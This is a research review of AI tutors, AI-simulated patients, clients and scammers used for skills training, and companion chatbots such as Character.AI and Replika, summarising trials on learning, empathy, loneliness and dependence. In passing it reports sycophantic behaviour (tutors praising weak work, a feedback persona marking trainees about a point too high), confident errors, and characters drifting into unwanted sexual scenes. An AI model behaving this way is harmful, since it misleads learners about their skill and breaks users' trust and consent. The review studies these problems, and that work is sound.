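The question on the next topic is the best test of learning, because students answered it without further help. Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better on it than those with human tutors, but the 95% interval, −1.4 to 12.4, includes zero. LearnLM's 10-point lead over written hints is much more certain. Eedi's chief impact officer discussed the result on the Mr Barton Maths Podcast episode *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*. The episode suggests that LearnLM's lead over human tutors may have come from its continued questioning, since tutors short of time tended to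 do some of the thinking for the student.

The supervisors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. About a fifth of the edits changed the persona or tone. Some supervisors deleted emojis, which one thought came across as "a bit fake". Oreopoulos and Low note that the platform presented the tutor to students as human. The trial therefore tested what LearnLM wrote, but not how students respond to a tutor they know is an AI.

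Eedi's *AI in Education 7* calls the trial a small first study and "not definitive proof". A 12-week follow-up in 2026 enrolled 1,525 students at 10 schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. The follow-up compares ordinary practice materials, human tutors, and two supervised AI tutors, one of which has information about the student's earlier work. Eedi planned to release the results in summer 2026, but they do not appear to be out yet.

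*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 AI tutors, working without a human supervisor, could teach students to answer questions in the style of the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The 2,383 participants, most aged 18 to 23, took a practice test in either maths or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor by text, with a human tutor by video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test.

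In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor. The researchers had decided to call the two kinds of tutor equivalent if the difference was reliably smaller than 4.09 points. That margin is generous when the whole benefit is about six points, but the AI tutors were at most 2.18 points behind within the 90% confidence interval. The results met the standard for equivalence in maths alone but not in verbal reasoning, where students with human tutors had higher average gains in all three areas tested. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, while the market rate for a human tutor was $75 an hour.

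These students volunteered, had one hour of tutoring and took the second test straight afterwards. The result shows how much a willing adult can learn from a general-purpose model in an hour, but not whether the learning lasts. It is also weak evidence of how much a reluctant 12-year-old in a remedial class would learn.

### Is it always better to withhold the answer?

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of research on AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Students generally did better when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither kind of use helped consistently. Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and none of the 52 establishes whether gains last beyond the short term.

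The review also includes some evidence against coaching. In one experiment, 199 American college students received feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answer immediately scored higher on the later test, although the others felt more encouraged. The results may differ from those in Turkey partly because these students got the answer after attempting the task, whereas GPT Base's users could ask for it before trying. An explanation may help students who have just made a mistake more than those who haven't yet thought about the problem.

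Ordinary chatbots can also help students who use them to learn. In a trial with 211 American undergraduates, those who studied an unfamiliar technical subject with generative AI knew more about it than those who used traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. The students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones at the time, but lost that advantage when they had to write without the AI. The essay comparison was exploratory, and students chose how to use the AI.

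Students may benefit from getting the right problems as well as good explanations. In a five-month programming course in Taiwan, 770 high-school students used the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software adjusted the difficulty to their performance, and they scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam. According to The Hechinger Report, they practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the first group, so extra practice may explain much of the benefit. Choosing problems for students also avoids a weakness of Khanmigo, which relies on students knowing what to ask.

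### Which harms have researchers measured?

The evidence is strongest for overreliance. Besides the Turkish trial, Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In a small Canadian study, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of the code.

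Another team looked for overreliance outside experiments by studying an American maths platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Students began to spend less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, where cheating was harder, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. The researchers did not observe who was using AI, but the pattern is consistent with students using it to skip the work. FutureEd quotes one of the researchers, Rismanchian, as worrying that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

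Counting an AI tutor's confident errors is easier than measuring how they affect learning. The tutors supervising LearnLM found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, though the model had been given an explanation of each misconception. In the GRE study, students disputed about 11% of the answers to maths problems that one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, had written for them, the highest rate among the AI tutors. Students may dispute correct answers, though, and accept wrong ones. Beginners are the least able to notice errors. If Maya told the algebra student that 3(x + 4) equals 3x + 4, the student would have no reason to object, because she already believed it.

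Sycophancy could lead a tutor to praise a poor essay, but there is less direct evidence on this because the main trials measured what students learned, not whether the tutor's praise was accurate. The experiment with GPT-5 shows that students can feel encouraged without learning more, and Walker and colleagues found in several studies that students enjoyed working with AI but learned no more. Schools therefore can't rely on students' ratings to detect flattery. A more direct test would be to submit the same weak essay to several tutors, sometimes with a note that the student is proud of it, and compare the feedback with a teacher's.

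### Personas of historical figures

An AI history tutor can play a historical figure for students to interview. This may make a lesson livelier, but the model is inventing words for a real person. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing while enslaving more than 600 people over his lifetime, and he freed very few of them. If a student asks a Jefferson persona whether he regrets this, the model may produce a moving apology in modern language. The student would then see a change of heart that never happened, instead of examining the contradiction between what Jefferson wrote and what he did.

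Such softening is plausible, because role-play personas keep much of the model's polite and cautious default character. But *Many Are My Names* and *ANIMASK*, which suggest this, did not test historical figures, and the trials in Turkey, Tennessee, Britain and Sierra Leone all covered maths. None of these studies shows how often a historical persona misrepresents someone's views or whether students remember the invented version.

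The conversational form makes the distortion harder to notice. A textbook author who writes "Jefferson probably felt guilty" is clearly making a judgement, but a persona that writes "I felt guilty every day" seems to be giving testimony. An operator could reduce the problem by having the persona quote surviving letters and mark everything else as a guess. Students could then check its answers against the documents, which is closer to what historians do.

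### Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a one-year moratorium for children up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14 (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The moratorium covers AI tutors and affects nearly 600,000 students. Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need teachers and human connection, and need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The city will study the technology's effects during the year.

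New York also banned companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high-school students may take part in supervised pilots for no more than 20 minutes a week. One pilot is of a maths tutor that coaches students step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning. There are exceptions for students with disabilities, those learning English and some career courses. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

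The Los Angeles restriction covers students of all ages. Before the restriction, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship. Senior administrators imposed the restriction on their own authority, and school board members learned of it at a committee meeting, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). The administrators said they were acting in the spirit of the board's vote in June to limit screen time. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction would stay in place while the district reviewed safeguards and the use of AI in teaching.

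Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, in the winter of 2022–23. Within months, officials in both cities were moving towards a more permissive approach (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

The trials partly support New York's reasoning. In Turkey, students who could get answers from a chatbot learned less. But they were in high school, where New York still allows some AI, and the tutor that gave hints did not harm learning. The Tennessee trial covered grades six to eight, so it is more relevant to the older children under New York's moratorium. Its gains were small and may have come from the practice exercises, so most of these students would probably lose little from a year without AI tutors. Students could lose more in places such as rural Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce.

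Restrictions at school do not stop students from using a chatbot at home. The Los Angeles moratorium applies to district-owned devices, and officials had not yet set a policy for other devices. A student there may lose access to a supervised tutor in class and still use ChatGPT to do her homework on her own phone.

Districts also depend on companies that build AI into other products. Gemini's presence on school laptops is already the subject of a lawsuit. In November, Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). The Los Angeles school district was still reviewing the announcement and might have to choose between its moratorium and Google Search.

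## Can simulated people teach practical skills?

A medical student can read about how to question a frightened patient, but getting good at it takes practice with another person. A chatbot can now play the patient at any hour and for less money than an actor. In two experiments, people who practised on a simulated person and got feedback showed more empathy in later simulated conversations than people who only practised. It is much less certain that such practice helps them with real people.

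### Building a practice partner

Designers have built simulated people for many kinds of trainees. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes training for helpline counsellors in which a simulated child contacts the helpline. *EducaSim* (2026) offers simulated students to teachers on large online programming courses. CommCoach, the subject of *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025), lets managers describe a difficult conversation they are facing and then rehearse it.

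A typical exercise combines a case file, hidden rules and feedback. Haber, Levi-Belz and colleagues (2026), in *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training*, studied a simulator in which the case file describes Ido, a 29-year-old colleague who has seemed distressed since a traumatic event. Ido's instructions also contain rules that the trainee does not see. He must not reveal suicidal thoughts before the tenth turn of the conversation, or agree to seek help before the twentieth. A trainee who immediately recommends a hotline will not succeed. The trainee has to build trust, ask directly about suicide and persuade Ido to accept help. When the conversation ends, the model switches to a second persona, a psychologist called Rotem, who comments on each step with examples from the transcript and gives a mark out of ten.

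Counting turns is a crude way to make a persona guarded, because a trainee who asks exactly the right question on the fifth turn gets no more out of Ido than one who asks it badly. Other designers leave the timing to the model. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) tested one such simulator, SimPatient, in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*. It is instructed to be "medically naïve and reluctant to volunteer information", so students have to draw the patient out.

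### Practice with and without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, recruited 94 counsellors with less than a year of experience. Each had a ten-minute text conversation with a simulated patient, practised on a second patient for 20 minutes, and then talked to a third for ten minutes. During the practice, one randomly chosen group also got AI feedback that pointed out strengths and weaknesses in their replies and suggested better wording. For example, when one trainee asked whether the patient's parents had noticed his efforts, the software suggested asking the patient to say more about those efforts.

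The researchers then used software to measure how often the trainees' messages showed particular skills. The table gives the change from the first conversation to the last, in percentage points.

| Share of messages containing | Practice only | Practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
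| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Only the difference in empathy between the two groups was statistically significant. Louie, Shah and colleagues suggest that trainees were learning from the patients' reactions. The patients were sceptical of suggestions, so both groups made fewer bad ones. But the patients reacted much the same whether or not a remark was empathetic, so trainees without feedback had little reason to keep trying to be empathetic. If this is right, simulated patients that react unrealistically can teach trainees bad habits.

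The study had no group that trained without AI, so it shows the value of adding feedback rather than the value of simulated patients. The software that scored the messages also made a fair number of errors.

A larger experiment gave a similar result for people who were not training to be counsellors. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI character who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. Each person had three conversations of about four minutes. Among people who only practised, 2.9% improved by more than measurement error would explain. Among those who also watched two short videos by a human coach, 9.0% did so, compared with 21.6% of those who got personal feedback from an AI coach and 26.3% of those who had both.

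The AI coach was much better than the videos at getting people to invite the character to say more. But the videos, which lasted 90 seconds in total, reduced unwanted advice about as much as the coach did, so some lessons may be simple enough to teach without a chatbot.

A language model scored the conversations on much the same principles the coach had taught, so participants might have learned only how to get high scores. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had independent people compare pairs of conversations, and their choices agreed with the scores.

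### Tests with examiners and actors

Wang and colleagues used a more independent measure, the practical exam that medical students take anyway. They randomly assigned 50 British students to the normal communication course with or without three months of SimPatient. Relative to the pass mark, students with SimPatient improved by 10.96 points and the others by 6.11. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 points worse with SimPatient to 22 points better. Even a clear advantage might have come from the extra practice, because the other group got nothing in place of SimPatient.

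*Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI patient with actors. The 378 medical students were due to try both, in random order. On ten-point scales, students' ratings of their own skills rose by 1.14 points after speaking to the AI patient and 1.50 after the session with an actor. They were also more satisfied with the actor session, even though each student did only one consultation in it and spent the rest of the time watching classmates. That session also included a clinical teacher and group discussion, so the actor may not account for the whole difference. The AI version cost £33.48 per student and the actor session cost £61.75.

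### Confidence, skill and real people

Tyrrell and colleagues measured only what students thought of their own skills, which can be misleading. In the study of novice counsellors, confidence rose by similar amounts with and without feedback, but empathy fell in the group that received none. Before practising, that group underrated their skills in listening and asking questions, relative to other participants, and afterwards they overrated them slightly. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that people who described themselves as empathetic were no better at expressing empathy.

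Trainees may also misjudge which exercises help them. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) followed 25 psychotherapy students for five weeks. After each practice session, the software randomly chose one of four ways to review it. Students gave the highest ratings to the exercise in which they compared their replies with the AI's alternatives and then wrote a revision, but they asked fewer strong questions in the next session. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying out techniques that the software did not measure. The drop may also be due to chance, because it was barely statistically significant and the study tested four skills.

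Confidence can still be useful, especially if fear stops people from starting a conversation. For *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) built a coach called Trucey that asks about the user's boss and then plays the boss in a rehearsal. In an experiment with 267 people, Trucey reduced fear more than ChatGPT or a written handbook did. But the handbook was easier to use and left people feeling more empowered, partly because they could see all the advice at once and return to it. The researchers did not observe whether anyone negotiated better.

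Knowledge does not guarantee skill either. In the pilot study *A multi-agent AI classroom based on dual-process reasoning hazards* (2026), 11 prospective physics teachers taught five simulated pupils, ranging from one who relied on mistaken intuitions to a near-expert. By the end of the course, the teachers were much better at diagnosing how pupils were thinking, but in the simulated classroom they asked all five much the same kinds of question. The pilot had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the simulation improved their diagnoses.

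None of these studies measured how trainees later performed with real patients, pupils or bosses. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of research in dental education, also found no study that had followed learners from practice with AI to work with real patients. Such follow-up would not be hard for some skills. For example, researchers could ask Trucey's users six months later whether they had requested a pay rise and what they got.

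### Clients who are too easy to help

Real clients often give short answers, change the subject or reject good advice, but simulated clients tend to be more obliging. The counselling experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) found them too compliant and formal, with little ambivalence or negative emotion. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) attributes such compliance to the training that makes language models cooperative, and proposes having the model work out a client's motives for resisting before replying.

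Simulated clients can also be too articulate. *PatientAct* (2026) lists signs of an artificial client, such as showing unrealistic insight into their own psychology, repeating the therapist's language, and solving their main problems in one session. Where a real client might say, "I dunno, I'm just tired," a simulated one might explain that his exhaustion comes from a lifelong need for approval, which leaves the trainee little to find out.

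Louie, Shah and colleagues tried to prevent this by using rules from experienced counsellors, such as "Don't be so self-aware or good at recognizing your own problems". At least 88 of the 94 trainees rated each patient as authentic. But novices have met few real clients, so they are not the best judges of realism.

Simple prompts can also produce stereotypes. One patient in the same study was a veteran who had lost access to his children partly because of substance abuse. A therapist had based him on her clinical experience, but a trainee who practised on no other veteran might come to expect the same problems in all of them. Later versions of SimPatient vary patients' demographics and social circumstances, which should help as long as the model does not give everyone from the same group the same personality.

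*It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) notes that AI patients sometimes change character or invent clinical details. A student who bases a diagnosis on an invented symptom may then get a bad mark despite sound reasoning.

*Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) points out that simulated pupils are useful to trainee teachers only if they make mistakes. The mistakes also have to resemble those of real children. For *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), Cao, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed eight trainee teachers and researchers about different versions of a simulated pupil. One version gave short, realistic answers, but these left teachers few chances to develop the pupil's thinking, so the most realistic simulation is not always the best for practice.

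### Feedback that is too kind

If practice works because of feedback, that feedback needs to be accurate. Haber and colleagues compared Rotem's marks for 54 conversations with those of three human raters. The AI's marks largely matched theirs on which conversations were better, with a correlation of 0.72, but were 1.2 points higher on average. On Rotem's scale, 5 or 6 means inconsistent skills and 7 or 8 means solid ones, so an extra point could lead someone to think they are ready when they are not. A high correlation does not rule out this error, because adding a point to every mark would not change the correlation.

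Sycophancy may explain some of the generous marking, though the study did not test this. Designers could correct a constant error by subtracting it from every mark, but written feedback that overlooks a serious mistake would be harder to correct. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) had six mental health professionals review simulated conversations by 12 trained peer supporters, who offer emotional support without being clinicians. The professionals noticed that the supporters had missed signs of distress and given advice too early. A trainee who makes such mistakes needs feedback from a person or from software that reliably detects them.

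### Practising on a swindler

Some trainees need a practice partner who tries to manipulate them. A persona playing an abusive husband might tell a trainee social worker that nobody will ever believe her. This would be cruel and manipulative if said to a real victim, but the trainee has agreed to the scene, knows it is meant to help her recognize such tactics, and can end it whenever she wants. The words may still upset her, but they are not meant to mislead her about her own life.

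*ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of agreement into a simulator that plays a fraudster. Before the conversation, students saw a disclaimer that the exercise was educational and might be distressing, with an instruction not to reveal real personal information. The chatbot then tried one of ten common scams, using text, voice and a picture of the supposed caller. If a student hesitated, it became more persuasive. An outright refusal ended the scam, and an exit keyword stopped the simulation immediately and gave access to support. Afterwards, the chatbot dropped the role, explained how it had tried to gain the student's trust, and asked the student to reflect on their choices.

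The researchers randomly assigned Chinese undergraduates to the simulator or to official reading material about the same scam, and 846 completed the study. The simulator group scored only about 0.15 standard deviations higher on a test of fraud awareness. Nine in ten participants had already had anti-fraud education, which may have left little room for improvement. The exact size of the effect is in doubt, because the difference is 0.86 points in the statistical model but only 0.33 points between the published averages (35.06 and 34.73). A gap of 0.33 points is too small to produce the reported significance, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

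Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* with 144 Chinese adults aged 50 and over. Everyone read about common scam tactics. One group did nothing more, another chatted with a simulated scammer, a third tried to talk a simulated victim out of falling for a scam, and a fourth read scam conversations. People who had talked to the scammer or the victim were better at identifying tactics in new examples than those who had only read the material, but they were not significantly more confident.

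Helping the victim may be the better exercise, although the difference between the two chat groups was not significant. Participants who helped the victim encountered all three planned tactics in 90% of conversations, compared with 35% for those who faced the scammer. Those facing the scammer often lost interest or left early. Leaving is the right response to a real scammer, but here it shortened the lesson.

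A month later, the groups no longer differed significantly. Only 84 people returned, so the study could have missed a lasting benefit. Because every test conversation was a scam, the results do not show whether participants could still recognize an honest offer. Neither trial tested whether people resisted a real attempt to defraud them.

The older adults knew that the exercise was about fraud and that they could stop at any time. A researcher stayed with them, ready to end the session if the chatbot went off script. But the researchers described the chat partner as "another person" and revealed the use of AI only afterwards, to avoid influencing people's reactions. The participants had therefore agreed to take part without knowing that they would be talking to an AI. This secrecy may not have been necessary. The students using ImmuniFraug had read a disclaimer about the simulation, and they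 still rated their immersion in the story at an average of 57 out of 77.

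## What do companion and story characters do for their users?

People who open a companion app or a platform like Character.AI usually want a love story, an adventure or some company. Talking to a friendly character tends to make them feel less lonely for a while, but most trials lasting two weeks or more have found no lasting drop in loneliness. Some people also grow more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. Evidence of more serious harm comes mainly from surveys of existing users and from forum posts, so it is hard to tell how common that harm is or what causes it.

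### What people do on Character.AI

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) found in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* that Character.AI users mainly wanted intimate role-play and stories that they could write together with the chatbot, and that some characters offered both. The team collected 5.76 million descriptions that users had written for characters and analysed 2,468 English ones, made up of 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts. The uses they found are more varied than in public debate, which tends to assume that users of these services want an artificial friend or partner.

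| Share of descriptions with | Most popular | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| One side holding power over the other | 26% | 16% |
| Possessive or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A character from existing fiction | 39% | 57% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organized crime | 8% | 3% |

An intimate relationship could be anything from a marriage to a hint of a secret crush. Of the popular descriptions that gave a gender, 87% included at least one man. When one side had more power, it was usually the character. The user might play his assistant, his hostage or someone in debt to his crime family. One character, "Mafia Boss Fling", had more than 133 million interactions.

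The descriptions show what creators intended and which characters attracted users, but not what those users typed. They may also understate companionship, because a user who returns to the same fictional husband every evening could be following a plot, looking for company, or both. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots the second time, 42% described theirs as a supportive companion, about as many as described it as a tool or assistant. Only 4% called it a romantic partner.

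### Stories, games and fan characters

A user can make a character by supplying just a name and a greeting. An invented smuggler called Captain Reyes might open with "You're late. The tide turns in an hour, and someone has sold us out." The player can reply as the traitor, a stowaway or the captain's long-lost sister, and the model continues the story from there. This gives the player more freedom than most video games, which offer a fixed set of choices. Unlike someone writing alone, the player doesn't know what will happen next. Some of the Reddit users enjoyed that surprise, and others used the chatbot to get past writer's block.

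More than half of the randomly chosen characters came from existing fiction, often anime series or video games such as *Genshin Impact*. Fans used them to continue a plot, change how it turned out or, in one case, put a character through therapy. Some descriptions set up a role-playing game with a cast and a setting. Fans had been acting out scenes together on internet forums long before they could do so with chatbots.

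Role-play with AI characters can be worthwhile entertainment even if it doesn't cure loneliness, just as a novel can, so trials that measure only loneliness or well-being will miss part of its value. A dark plot doesn't make it harmful when the user has agreed to it. Role-play also helped some users outside the story. One acted out situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt, and another felt healthier after talking to parent-like characters.

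The agreement breaks down when the chatbot changes the kind of story. Some users complained that characters had turned family scenes sexual, and one posted an example of sexual coercion with a warning to other readers. Far more complained that Character.AI's filters cut off romantic scenes, sometimes mid-reply. Stricter filters would block unwanted scenes but also spoil stories that other adults have chosen. Kieserman and colleagues suggest adopting tags and content warnings like those on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, so that users can hide intimate characters. Tags would not help, though, when a chatbot departs from its description.

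### Does talking to a companion reduce loneliness?

The main evidence of benefit comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2024) in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, they randomly assigned adults to spend 15 minutes in different ways and had them rate their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| How people spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Before | After |
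|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points (roughly 0.25 SD) with either the AI companion or another person. The change after watching YouTube could be due to chance, and people who did nothing felt lonelier. But each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the AI and the human partner. The result for people who mistook the AI for a person is even less reliable. Only 37% believed the deception, and the researchers excluded the rest, so the people who remained were no longer a random group.

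A larger experiment by De Freitas and colleagues tested the persona itself by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model but with different instructions. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with a caring companion called Jessie, by 2.1 points with a formal assistant, and not at all with a chatbot that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar. An operator can therefore change how lonely someone feels by rewriting a prompt. People also felt more "heard" by Jessie, at 71 out of 100 compared with 25 for the assistant, and the researchers think this explains much of the benefit.

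The relief was brief, though. In a week-long study, 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a conversation. But they averaged 36.6 points before each conversation, about the same as a control group who only answered daily questions. Loneliness declined gradually in both groups over the week, so Jessie probably didn't cause that decline. The journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) describes the effect as "momentary reductions".

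Longer trials have tested whether the effects of such moments accumulate. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly matched fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing a one-sentence diary entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of around 9%. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, but chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than the diary did.

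Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were less likely to express empathy in return. Ruo-Ning Li, the study's lead author, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. The comparison may also have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the students had briefly met their partners in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A new student can also easily meet a texting partner again on campus, while a housebound person may have nobody to text. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people.

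In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults either use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects, good or bad, on their social lives, but this is a correlation.

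The Flourish trial is a partial exception, because loneliness fell slightly faster with the app. But its chatbot encouraged users to do things with other people, which may explain the benefit.

### Emotional dependence

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort, find it hard to cut back, and the reliance crowds out other parts of their life. Frequent use alone doesn't qualify. For example, someone who plays an interactive story for two hours every evening may happily skip it when friends visit.

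*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

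People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier scores. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers randomized the kind of conversation but not its length. Someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of just under 28, so few were heavy users by ordinary standards. Across the whole sample, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might explain both changes.

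At equal amounts of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, so a more humanlike chatbot did not always produce more dependence. But this comparison may make voice look better than it was, because people also used it for longer. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 by text. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

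Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in warmth. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make the model seek a relationship with the user. They varied its strength and direction to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very affectionate. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

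In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end they were keener to have an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants followed that pattern. The researchers estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and that having warm, emotional conversations instead of cold, political ones produced one for every 11.

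These are early signs of dependence, not diagnoses. Kirk and colleagues measured "wanting" by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the rate was also high among people who had talked to the coldest version.

The warm versions were no better for users' emotional or social health than the cold ones. Users liked a moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the most affectionate version put them off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from their test model's default warmth to that moderate level. A developer that trains on users' first impressions could therefore produce a chatbot that people become attached to but gain little from.

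### What users write on Reddit

Forum posts describe more severe problems than any of these trials found. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. Romantic partners were often associated with using the chatbot to change one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption to relationships and personal goals was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), so a practical persona may carry risks too. But the researchers inferred the signs from what people wrote, and some are weak evidence of addiction, since many people also phone a friend or put on music to change their mood.

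In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched 895,600 posts in 260 communities and selected 3,930 that seemed relevant to users aged 13 to 17. The posts described users finding comfort, exploring their identity and practising relationships, but also becoming emotionally dependent, having trouble at school and using chatbots in place of people. Some users felt guilty or obliged towards a character even though they knew it was artificial.

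Memory and role-play shaped many of these relationships. A character that remembers a teenager's secrets seems to share a past with her, so if it later forgets them, she may feel let down by a friend rather than annoyed at a software fault. Characters also drifted into romantic or sexual roles that users had not wanted. An adult may recognize this as the model failing to stay in character, but a 14-year-old could wonder what she did to invite it.

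Neither analysis can show how common these experiences are, because people choose whether to post. Suppose 1% of a platform's million users are in trouble. If one in ten of those 10,000 people writes a post, they produce 1,000 posts. If one in a thousand of the other users writes one, they add 990. About half the posts would then describe a problem that affects 1% of users.

The researchers' choices skew the samples further. Agarwal and colleagues drew 62% of their posts from the Replika community and took only popular posts from the much larger Character.AI community. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words related to attachment, distress and overuse, and used a language model to guess the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of teachers and exams.

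Posts are more useful for learning how people experience the same habit differently. In Kieserman and colleagues' sample, one user had averaged almost seven hours a day on Character.AI and felt lonelier as a result, while another was grateful that the platform was drawing them away from more harmful addictions.

### Does loneliness lead to heavy use, or the reverse?

In the trial of the therapy chatbot Kai, the loneliest students wrote roughly twice as much as the least lonely, so loneliness probably drives some heavy use. To find out whether heavy use also makes people lonelier, researchers need to see whether loneliness or use changes first.

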